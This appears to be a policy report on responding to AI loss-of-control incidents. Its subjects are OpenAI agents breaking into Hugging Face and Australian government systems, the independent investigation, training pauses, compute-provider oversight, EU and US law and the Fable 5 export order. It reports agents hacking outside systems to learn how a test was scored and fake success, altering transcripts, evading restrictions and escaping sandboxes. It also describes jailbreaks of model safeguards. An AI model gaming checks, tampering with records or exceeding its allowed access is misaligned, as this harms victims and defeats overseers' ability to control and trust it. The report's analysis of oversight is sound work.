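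The outside investigators also corrected OpenAI's first explanation. When OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July, it said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test answers. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fake success. Many of the agents already believed that OpenAI had given them an impossible task and that the scoring program would check how they had got their answer.

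Hiding the answers better wouldn't have removed the agents' incentive to look for them, but giving the agents tasks they could complete, or rewarding them for reporting when they couldn't, might have. OpenAI has since started training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken.

The investigation had serious limits, however, and its authors were open about them:

- OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and agreed to seven questions, one of which it had asked for itself.
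- OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public, and removed some details of how it had trained the main model.
- The investigators couldn't run the main model to see how it behaved in other situations.
- They had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack.
- Agents had altered a small part of the record in about 7% of the transcripts.

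The investigators caught several mistakes by the AI they used for the analysis and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. The investigators couldn't have covered so much material in six days without AI help, but a model from another company would have been a better choice.

A bigger problem is that the agreement kept them from asking about the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, OpenAI's own investigation, its plans for improvement, and the incidents in training that had begun in May. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did, but only OpenAI's account of why its staff missed the warnings. On the day both reports came out, Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed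 everything.

Wijk and colleagues nevertheless called the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI had given them more than a thousand transcripts and invited them back twice after an initial two days. A reader commenting on a forum copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, criticized OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader called for the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have.

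Both have a point. A voluntary agreement brought experts on site within nine days of OpenAI's announcement, while the evidence was fresh, which a new law could hardly have done. But a voluntary agreement can let the company under investigation choose which questions the experts ask, a choice airlines don't get in crash investigations.

### Two pauses in training

Only the developer could decide on its own to stop making models like these until it had better controls. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. The pause affected the latest models meant for release and covered their reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. On 26 August OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold.

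OpenAI also now sends the most serious alerts to staff who are on call at all hours. Under a new rule, they should pause whatever set off an alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The new rules faced a real test on 20 September. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) describes how an internal model, while trying to identify someone mentioned in a blog, got around a restriction and put a question to an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run continued for about another two and a half hours, because an automatic shutdown that staff expected didn't happen and nobody immediately noticed. (UA.News dates the incident to 2 September, but an 11-day pause that ended on 1 October fits the later date.)

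This was a clear improvement on July, when agents attacked another company for more than two days without OpenAI noticing. The alert was quick enough, but if the 30-minute rule applied, staff took about five times as long as it allows. A single question to a chatbot probably did no damage. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face took about 320 actions an hour on the busiest day, so a similar delay of about two and a half hours would have given them time for about 800 more actions.

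OpenAI then paused training and internal use of its most capable models, its second pause in three months (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). The French site Le Recul objected in *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) that OpenAI released a new model, which it rated "critical" in cybersecurity, four days after announcing this pause. The two decisions may be consistent, because a model can be safer behind a public product's filters than in training without them. But they show that a company decides what its own pause covers.

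Training resumed on 1 October without live internet access. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, that it now monitors every internal use of its frontier models that involves tools. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

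### Governments and the Medicare case

Governments seem to have played little part in stopping the July attack. Hugging Face reported it to the police, but its own staff had already removed the intruders. OpenAI's account of its response credits outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood, Hugging Face and JFrog, whose software the agents had exploited to get online. It doesn't name a government agency, though one may have helped privately.

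The police report also became harder to pursue once the attackers turned out to be AI agents. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

Government testing before release might not have caught the problem either, because OpenAI never meant to release the research model that drove the attack. To cover this danger, testers would need access to the models a company uses only internally, while those models are still in training.

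Le Recul reports that OpenAI's models also got into four Australian government systems. They gained access to the system of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the models gained access.

OpenAI found out in August, so between 44 and 74 of those days passed before it knew and between 10 and 40 afterwards. A legal duty to tell victims within three days would therefore have brought the news forward by 7 to 37 days. Only better monitoring by OpenAI or the Australian authorities could have shortened the time before OpenAI knew. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, which shows that it can notify a victim quickly, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in.

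Software maintainers can also act as defenders, though no agency lists them as such. They decide which changes go into a program, so they can stop a dangerous one without knowing whether a person or an AI model wrote it. During a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, one maintainer rejected malicious code. A single refusal is weak evidence, and volunteers who are now overwhelmed by reports of software flaws may not always have time to review changes so carefully. Still, it is a reason to treat funding for maintainers as protection against runaway AI agents as well as hackers.

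### Is the developer the right first defender?

A developer is far better placed than anyone else to stop agents that run on its own machines. An agency that wanted to stop OpenAI's agents would have had to contact OpenAI. The company's staff also understood the test, could read the agents' reasoning and knew which models had features in common. When they finally looked in the right place, they found the link to Hugging Face within about a day.

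OpenAI had more information about the attack than anyone else but noticed it later than Hugging Face did, partly because its staff expected strange behaviour during a hacking test. A victim can notice an attack more easily, because any unauthorised access to its network is a bad sign. This is a reason to give victims a fast way to contact every large AI developer. Hugging Face knew by 16 July that AI agents were responsible, but not which company to contact. It could have sent the same technical traces to all the main developers and asked each to search its records.

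Such a request would work only if developers could answer it quickly and honestly. A company that recognised its own server in the list would have to admit to an expensive and embarrassing failure. OpenAI admitted this within a day of finding the link, though it titled its announcement as a partnership with Hugging Face to address a security incident. A smaller company close to bankruptcy might hesitate longer.

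The same conflict of interest affects decisions about what is safe. OpenAI's pauses were costly, which suggests that it took the problem seriously, but it also decided when to end them. It resumed training on 1 October, and on 23 October METR and Redwood announced that they had found several new weaknesses in its internal systems. 24.kg's *После усиления защиты OpenAI возобновила обучение ИИ-моделей* reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in the protections it was using, but that the researchers hadn't confirmed that every problem was solved.

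The case for relying on the developer also assumes that the developer is running the model. OpenAI expects many other models, including some with public weights, to reach similar abilities soon. If a small firm downloads and runs one of these models and its agents escape, that firm would have to act first, probably with far fewer staff than OpenAI. The developer should therefore act first while it runs the model, but it shouldn't be the only party watching or judging whether the danger has passed.

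### Emergency plans and outside evaluators

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), by the research institute RAND, considers how to detect such incidents, pass the warning to people who can act, and contain the system. In July 2026, OpenAI was weakest at passing on the warning. Staff had spotted unusual activity in May, June and early July, and the company could contain the agents once it decided to.

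OpenAI's new plan focuses on this weakness. It will define which behaviour staff must escalate, such as an attempt to get around a security boundary or unauthorised cooperation between agents. It will also name the teams that must take part in the response and specify who may stop a run, isolate a system, tell the victims and approve a restart. OpenAI is building a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert.

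These are sensible measures, and the events of 20 September show why a company has to practise them. The monitor and the reviewer both worked as intended, but staff had relied on a shutdown that didn't work. A regular drill, in which someone sets off a false alarm and times how long the run continues, could have revealed this. OpenAI already has teams of its own models try to escape from its research systems. It could also test its staff with these drills and publish the times.

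A company's internal plan can't settle who checks the company. METR wants AI companies to track incidents like this one and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It also wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and study their training data, neither of which OpenAI allowed in August.

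METR does this kind of work and would gain influence from such a system, but its argument is still strong. The August investigators couldn't establish how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Those questions matter most for preventing another attack, and answering them probably requires the access METR is asking for.

Embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company all the time, would go further because they don't have to wait for an accident and an invitation. They might have heard about the agents' messages in May, when one of OpenAI's teams first saw them, and could have asked why the hacking tests were continuing. But they would also see trade secrets, and after years in a company's offices they may come to think like its staff. Fixed terms and payment from someone other than the company would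 help with the second problem.

The work METR and Redwood reported in October was a step in this direction, because they examined OpenAI's current defences and not just a past attack. They could also say publicly that they hadn't confirmed all the repairs, but they couldn't order OpenAI to delay training until they had. An evaluator without that power can still influence the company if it has promised in advance to publish its reasons whenever it goes ahead against the evaluator's advice.

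## Compute providers: identifying customers and refusing service

OpenAI could shut down its runaway agents because their models ran on servers it controlled. If a small firm downloads a similar model and runs it on rented chips, the compute provider may be the only other company that can shut it down. A provider can also refuse a customer before anything goes wrong. To use either power well, the provider has to know who is renting its chips and roughly what for, but cloud companies generally design their services so that they can't read customers' code or data.

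### The 2024 proposal to identify foreign customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those that trained large AI models. Arnold & Porter's *Dept of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product* (2024) traces the proposal to two presidential orders. President Trump's Executive Order 13984, signed on 19 January 2021, required the department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. Executive Order 14110 extended this to foreign resellers of American cloud services and added the requirement to report AI training.

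The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the Commerce Department's export-control office, carries out such orders under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That law lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency, which is probably why the proposal did not cover American customers, no matter how many chips they rented.

A cloud company would have had to:

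- collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and verify their identities;
- certify its checks to the government every year, and answer for its foreign resellers' checks;
- report any foreign customer it knew to be training a large model that could help with cyberattacks, and describe the training run;
- restrict or close accounts that foreign hackers were using.

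Commerce could also have barred particular foreigners, or customers in particular countries, from American cloud services, according to Security Magazine (2024). Companies would have had a year to set up their checks and could have faced civil or criminal penalties for breaking the rule.

Law firms that advise the industry warned of the cost and complained that nobody could tell which models the rule covered. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* points out that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model, because the Commerce Department had left the technical limits for later. The department could have answered this complaint by publishing a numerical threshold. The objection that the rule didn't apply to foreign cloud companies is harder to answer, since a customer with something to hide could have rented from one of them.

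The duty to report also depended on what the company knew. A provider that never asked what its customers were training would have had little to report, so the rule gave providers a reason not to ask. Commerce seems to have seen this problem, since Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* notes that the department asked which warning signs should create a presumption that a customer was training such a model.

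The Commerce Department doesn't appear to have finalized the proposal. In January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks are based on an order he issued in 2021, so the department could probably still revive them.

### Four roles for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles compute providers could play: securing models, keeping records, verifying what customers say, and enforcing rules by limiting or ending service.

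Compute providers already handle much of the security. They guard the buildings, update the software built into the machines and keep each customer's work separate from the others'. Customers are responsible for their own passwords, staff and permissions. Heim and colleagues judge that if both sides do their part, this arrangement stops most opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not a skilled team working for a foreign state.

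Record keeping is the easiest role for a compute provider to add, because it already has to track usage to bill customers. If an attack comes from a rented server, investigators can use billing records to find the account that paid for the server. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers keep the detailed records confidential unless an investigation or court case requires them.

Verification is harder, because a provider sees some things about a customer much more clearly than others.

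| What the provider has | What it can reveal | How a customer could mislead the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment card, internet address, login times | Who is renting | Fake much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours rented | The most computing the customer could have done | Almost impossible, since the provider owns the chips |
| Electricity use, traffic between machines | Whether the customer is probably training a model or running one | Disguise the work, probably at some cost in speed |
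| How busy each chip and its memory are (only some providers collect this) | The same, in more detail | Disguise the work, probably at some cost in speed |
| Code, data and the model itself | What the customer is actually making | No need, because providers don't normally look |

Training a very large model has a recognisable pattern. Tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data with each other in regular ways and have little contact with the internet. In one experiment, software using only such technical signals recognised different kinds of AI work with 95% accuracy.

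That result probably overstates the method's accuracy, because the researchers ran most of the jobs themselves, on a few types of machine, and nobody was trying to fool them. Even a 5% error rate is high if each mistake may lead to a report to the government. At that rate, a provider that classified 2,000 large jobs a month (an invented figure) would get about 100 wrong. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing, comparing the declaration with the signals, and having staff follow up doubtful cases.

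Confidentiality and encryption are more serious obstacles than privacy law. European data protection law mainly protects individuals, and the customers who matter here are mostly companies renting thousands of chips. But without access to a customer's data, a provider can't tell whether a model was trained on virus genomes or on novels. Confidential computing might eventually help. It runs a program in a protected part of the chip that even the data centre's owner can't read, and it could let a customer prove a particular fact about the work without revealing anything else. But it isn't yet ready to do this for the largest models, and a customer with bad intentions would want the secrecy but refuse to supply the proof.

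Providers can easily close an account, and routinely do, but they currently can't refuse to host one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data, because they don't know which model is running. A provider would usually need a tip from the police, a developer or a victim, as Modal did when OpenAI's agents were using its platform in July 2026.

### Why training is easier to see than misuse

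Suppose a customer wants to train a model using 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which Executive Order 14110 required developers to report. A good AI chip can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the job would take about 69 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. If each chip draws 700 watts, the chips alone would use 70 megawatts throughout, and the provider would almost certainly notice.

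The table compares this with two smaller jobs. The price of $2 per chip-hour and the figures for the harmful task are illustrative.

| Job | Chip-hours | One way to do it | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a large general model (10²⁶ operations) | 69 million | 100,000 chips for 29 days | $139 million |
| Train a biology model (10²³ operations) | 69,000 | 100 chips for 29 days | $139,000 |
| Run a finished model for one harmful task | 40 | 8 chips for 5 hours | $80 |

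The biology model is the most troubling of the three. The 2023 order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a small specialised model may be dangerous too. But renting 100 chips for a month is ordinary for a start-up or a university, and the provider can't see that the training data are viral sequences. An $80 job would attract even less notice, so someone who has downloaded or stolen a model could use it to plan an attack without anything odd appearing on the bill.

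Compute providers are well placed to notice a company secretly training a very large model, but they would struggle to notice someone misusing a finished one. They have a better chance if the misuse takes a lot of computing power or draws complaints. For example, a criminal who serves a stolen model to thousands of customers needs many chips for a long time, and the victims of an AI program that spreads from machine to machine may complain.

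Training also takes less computing as methods improve. If a developer could get the same abilities with a tenth of the computing, the largest job in the table would need only 10,000 chips for 29 days. A fixed limit would miss that job, and a lower limit would include many more harmless customers.

### How Microsoft acted against Storm-2139

In the summer of 2024, Microsoft found people using stolen digital keys to get into its Azure OpenAI Service, which runs OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Some keys belonged to companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. The thieves' software identified which phrases triggered the service's filters, so that users could avoid those phrases.

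Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a three-layered group that the company called Storm-2139. Some members wrote the tools, others adapted them and sold access, and the buyers made forbidden images, many of them sexual images of celebrities.

Microsoft could cancel the stolen access itself, but it had no power over the website the group depended on. In December 2024 it sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. The court granted a temporary restraining order, a short emergency measure, and then a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the case continues. These orders let Microsoft seize the website. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the case to the police in several countries.

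Identity checks on customers would have done little here, because the account holders were the victims and someone else was using their accounts. Microsoft needed to notice that misuse, which is why a provider has to keep monitoring accounts after it approves a customer.

The case also shows how much more slowly a provider acts outside its own systems. A provider can cancel a key in moments, but Microsoft went to court four or five months after it first discovered the activity. teiss' *Microsoft Sues Cybercriminals for Breaching Azure OpenAI Platform* reports evidence that the group had also targeted OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google, so losing Microsoft's service may not have stopped the group's customers. Microsoft cites members blaming one another online as a sign that the lawsuit worked. That suggests they were frightened, but Microsoft gave no figures for how much of the abuse stopped.

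The method can at least be repeated. In September 2025, Microsoft used a New York court order to seize 338 websites belonging to a service that helped criminals steal passwords (Microsoft, 2025). That case didn't involve AI misuse, but the same kind of order could close a site that sells access to a dangerous model. A company that only rents out chips would have a harder time collecting the evidence than Microsoft did in the AI case, because Microsoft ran the AI service and could see much more of what the thieves did with it.

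### Chips in other countries

The US has restricted sales of advanced chips to China for years, but Chinese companies could legally rent many of the same chips elsewhere. In January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, TikTok's creator, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. Those companies already knew who ByteDance was, so they needed a rule about whether they could serve it rather than an identity check.

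The US Commerce Department issued a rule in November 2026. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will give more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or any of about twenty other places. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already delivered. An overseas data centre that starts renting them to such a company needs its own licence, and a centre that was already doing so has until 17 February 2027 to get one.

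The rule requires suppliers to find out whether a data centre checks who owns its customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that a supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use if the data centre won't answer. This is better than the 2024 proposal, which let a company avoid reporting by staying ignorant.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that export officials use for chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays an estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips. At the speed in the earlier example, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to train the large general model but less than four days to train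 the biology model. The rule should therefore make it much harder for Chinese companies to train leading models abroad, but will do very little about small dangerous ones.

The rule also depends on where a customer has its headquarters rather than what it uses the chips for. An overseas data centre may need a licence to rent chips to a Chinese games company, but it can rent any number of chips to an unknown firm from a friendly country without a licence. Computing used only to recommend products or videos is exempt, but the exemption requires a filing with Commerce, and a data centre that can't read its customers' code will struggle to confirm that they use the chips for nothing else. Because the rule regulates exports, it appears not to cover chips that American companies keep in the United States, which the 2024 proposal would have covered.

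A court might reject part of the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that selling computing capacity wasn't an export, because nothing was shipped to the customer. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers, apparently because it thought its existing ones weren't enough. The rule's legal basis is stronger where it controls the sale of chips than where it controls what their foreign owner later does with them.

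That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would settle most of the question by letting Commerce control access to American chips over a network when their use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, but the Senate doesn't appear to have voted on it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to add three other chip bills to the annual defence bill. If the Remote Access Security Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They may want to change it anyway, since IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticises the Senate version for defining cloud services too narrowly.

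### Providers with a stake in the customer

The companies with the most capable models are often the hardest for a provider to police. Google and Meta own their data centres, so they are their own compute providers. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A provider that cut off a developer it had invested in would lose a very large customer and damage its own investment.

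Heim and colleagues want the same rules to apply when a company uses its own chips, so that it can't avoid them by claiming to have no customer. The company would then have to keep records, but it would still be checking itself by reporting on its own training. An outside auditor could compare its reports with its electricity bills and chip purchases, which are harder to falsify. Without a check like this, compute providers will mostly police small and unfamiliar customers.

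Developers can also spread a training run over several providers, much as criminals split a large bank deposit into small ones to avoid a report. If a customer divided the 100,000 chips in the earlier example equally among 20 providers, each would see 5,000 chips in use for a month. That is a large order, but not obviously one for training a record-breaking model. Only someone with all 20 providers' records could work out the total. Splitting the run may slow it down, because the sites have to exchange huge amounts of data. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that training a large system required chips in one place. The November rule already counts linked data centres together, but a company could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected ones.

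### When a provider makes a mistake

A cloud company that wrongly closes an account can take a hospital's records or a bank's payments offline within seconds, whereas a DNA company that wrongly refuses an order delays an experiment. A cloud company may also cut off a customer to weaken a competitor, since several large providers sell AI models that compete with their customers' models. Governments could abuse the power by pressuring a provider to drop a company they dislike.

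There are good reasons to limit how providers use their power to refuse service. Heim and colleagues list milder steps than closing an account, such as stopping one job, reducing the number of chips a customer can use, or holding a job while staff ask the customer about it, as banks do with suspicious payments. A provider could also tell the customer why it acted and offer a quick appeal to someone outside the company.

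How much a compute provider should check before cutting off service depends on how fast the harm could happen. A month-long training run leaves time to ask the customer for an explanation, and to call the authorities if the answer makes no sense. If a rented server is attacking other companies, the provider should disconnect that server immediately and investigate afterwards, while leaving the customer's other machines running.

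## Government powers to compel AI developers

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI decided for itself when to pause and resume its training. A government can compel a developer to report what it knows or withdraw a model, rather than leave such decisions to the company. The European Union's AI Act provides for both. American state laws mainly require reports, and Congress has passed no law written for either purpose. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls instead, and Anthropic's two newest models went offline for everyone.

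### The EU can ask for a recall

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The strictest duties, in Article 55, apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

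| Article | What the Commission can do | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | A request that gives its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate the model itself | Inadequate information from the developer, or a suspected systemic risk |
| 93 | Ask the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | For reducing a risk, an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" |
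| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Preliminary findings, which the developer can answer |

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may only "request" that a developer reduce a risk or recall a model, but it can fine a developer that refuses. The Commission must evaluate the model before requesting that a developer reduce a risk, but the article doesn't repeat this condition for a recall. In an emergency, the Commission could therefore argue that it may request a recall immediately if this is "necessary and appropriate". A developer would probably dispute that in court, since a recall is much harsher than a measure such as a new filter. The AI Office can also start with a structured dialogue, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission can make binding.

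When the AI Office evaluates a model, the European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to appoint independent experts and get access to the model, including its source code. The law firm CMS noted that a draft of the detailed rules also mentioned the model's weights. Access to the weights would let testers remove the model's safeguards.

The 3% limit exceeds €15 million for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which is large enough to influence its decisions.

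So far the Commission has used only its power to demand information. *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) dates the first requests to 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August. The Commission required more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with copyright law and to describe their training data. It sent separate requests about safety to some leading developers.

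In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the Hugging Face attack and three break-ins by Claude. Claude had reached the real internet because Anthropic's testing partner had set up an exercise wrongly. The AI Office had found that the documents both companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

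KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the companies' replies arrived on 24 November, 114 days after the Commission gained its powers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. That pace may suit an investigation of past mistakes, but it would be far too slow to stop a model that was still attacking people.

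The companies may also argue that the Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if the model escapes and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

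On that reading, the duty to take precautions would begin only after the precautions had failed. Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument because it includes risks that arise while a company develops a model. The Commission may also have an easier case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale when it ran a small share of the agents in the July attack.

### State laws require reports

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also has a law, SB 315. The California and New York laws are similar but set different deadlines for developers to report.

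| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Developers who can be fined | Those with annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| What they must report | Critical safety incidents | The same |
| Who receives the report | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
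| Deadline for telling that office | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In California, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Neither state's office can order a developer to withdraw a model. California's office can pass the report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, and the state's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report. But a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

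California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers:

- death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights;
- death or injury from loss of control;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows the catastrophic risk has grown.

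A laboratory result showing that a model can design a toxin fits none of these. Even the July attack may not qualify, because it injured nobody. OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents' behaviour counted as deceiving the company, which is debatable. SB 53 also doesn't require developers to tell an incident's victims, so it wouldn't have made OpenAI notify Australia sooner.

One part of SB 53 does cover unreleased models. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. This could cover a research model like the one behind the July attack, though a quarterly summary would have done little to help Hugging Face.

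President Trump wants a single national AI policy instead of separate state laws. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 stays in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. If Congress overrode it without creating a federal duty to report dangerous incidents, American developers could keep most of them to themselves.

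### The federal government has promises and older powers

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House. According to the Associated Press, they promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce those promises in court. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". The White House task force's proposals in November dealt with liability for cyberattacks. Liability may make companies more careful, but it doesn't let officials stop a model.

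Several older laws might let the government compel AI developers to act. The Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers' and collect information from industry, and it was the basis for the 2023 reporting requirement, which has been revoked. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for the 2024 proposal on cloud customers, applies only to dealings with foreigners. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 governs what foreigners may receive. Congress wrote none of these laws to take a product off the American market, but the Commerce Department used the Export Control Reform Act against Fable 5.

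### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbidding it to give any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, access to either model without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened civil and criminal penalties. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

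The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, though outsiders could check part of the claim because one of the models, Kimi K2.7, came from another company. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

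In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the export-control office BIS, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and didn't need to. According to S&P Global (2026), he declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained to the White House before the order, as The Wall Street Journal had reported. Kessler said the decision was "based on our evaluation of the risks", and that the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, was responsible for such evaluations.

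Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers at Mayer Brown doubted that these were enough. Their *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had long advised companies that using software over the internet wasn't an export. A licence requirement for every foreigner also goes much further than a rule about a few hostile intelligence services. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, but Lutnick withdrew it before the case could settle the question.

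On 26 June he allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests than the old filter. The company says CAISI's testers agreed that its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had also promised to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on future releases.

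The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its promises or circumstances change. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for doing this and offers no hearing or appeal. Other developers have noticed, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned at the hearing that BIS could restrict the models of developers that stay out of the government's voluntary testing arrangement. The executive order of 2 June explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, but developers may not feel free to refuse voluntary testing after seeing a rival's product become unavailable for 18 days.

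Export controls are still a poor way to recall a dangerous model. The order took Fable 5 away from Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American. If developers start checking nationality, the next order could leave a model available to American criminals. The order also cut off organisations that were using Mythos 5 to repair software. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the model weakened allied countries' cyber defences.

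### One report under each law

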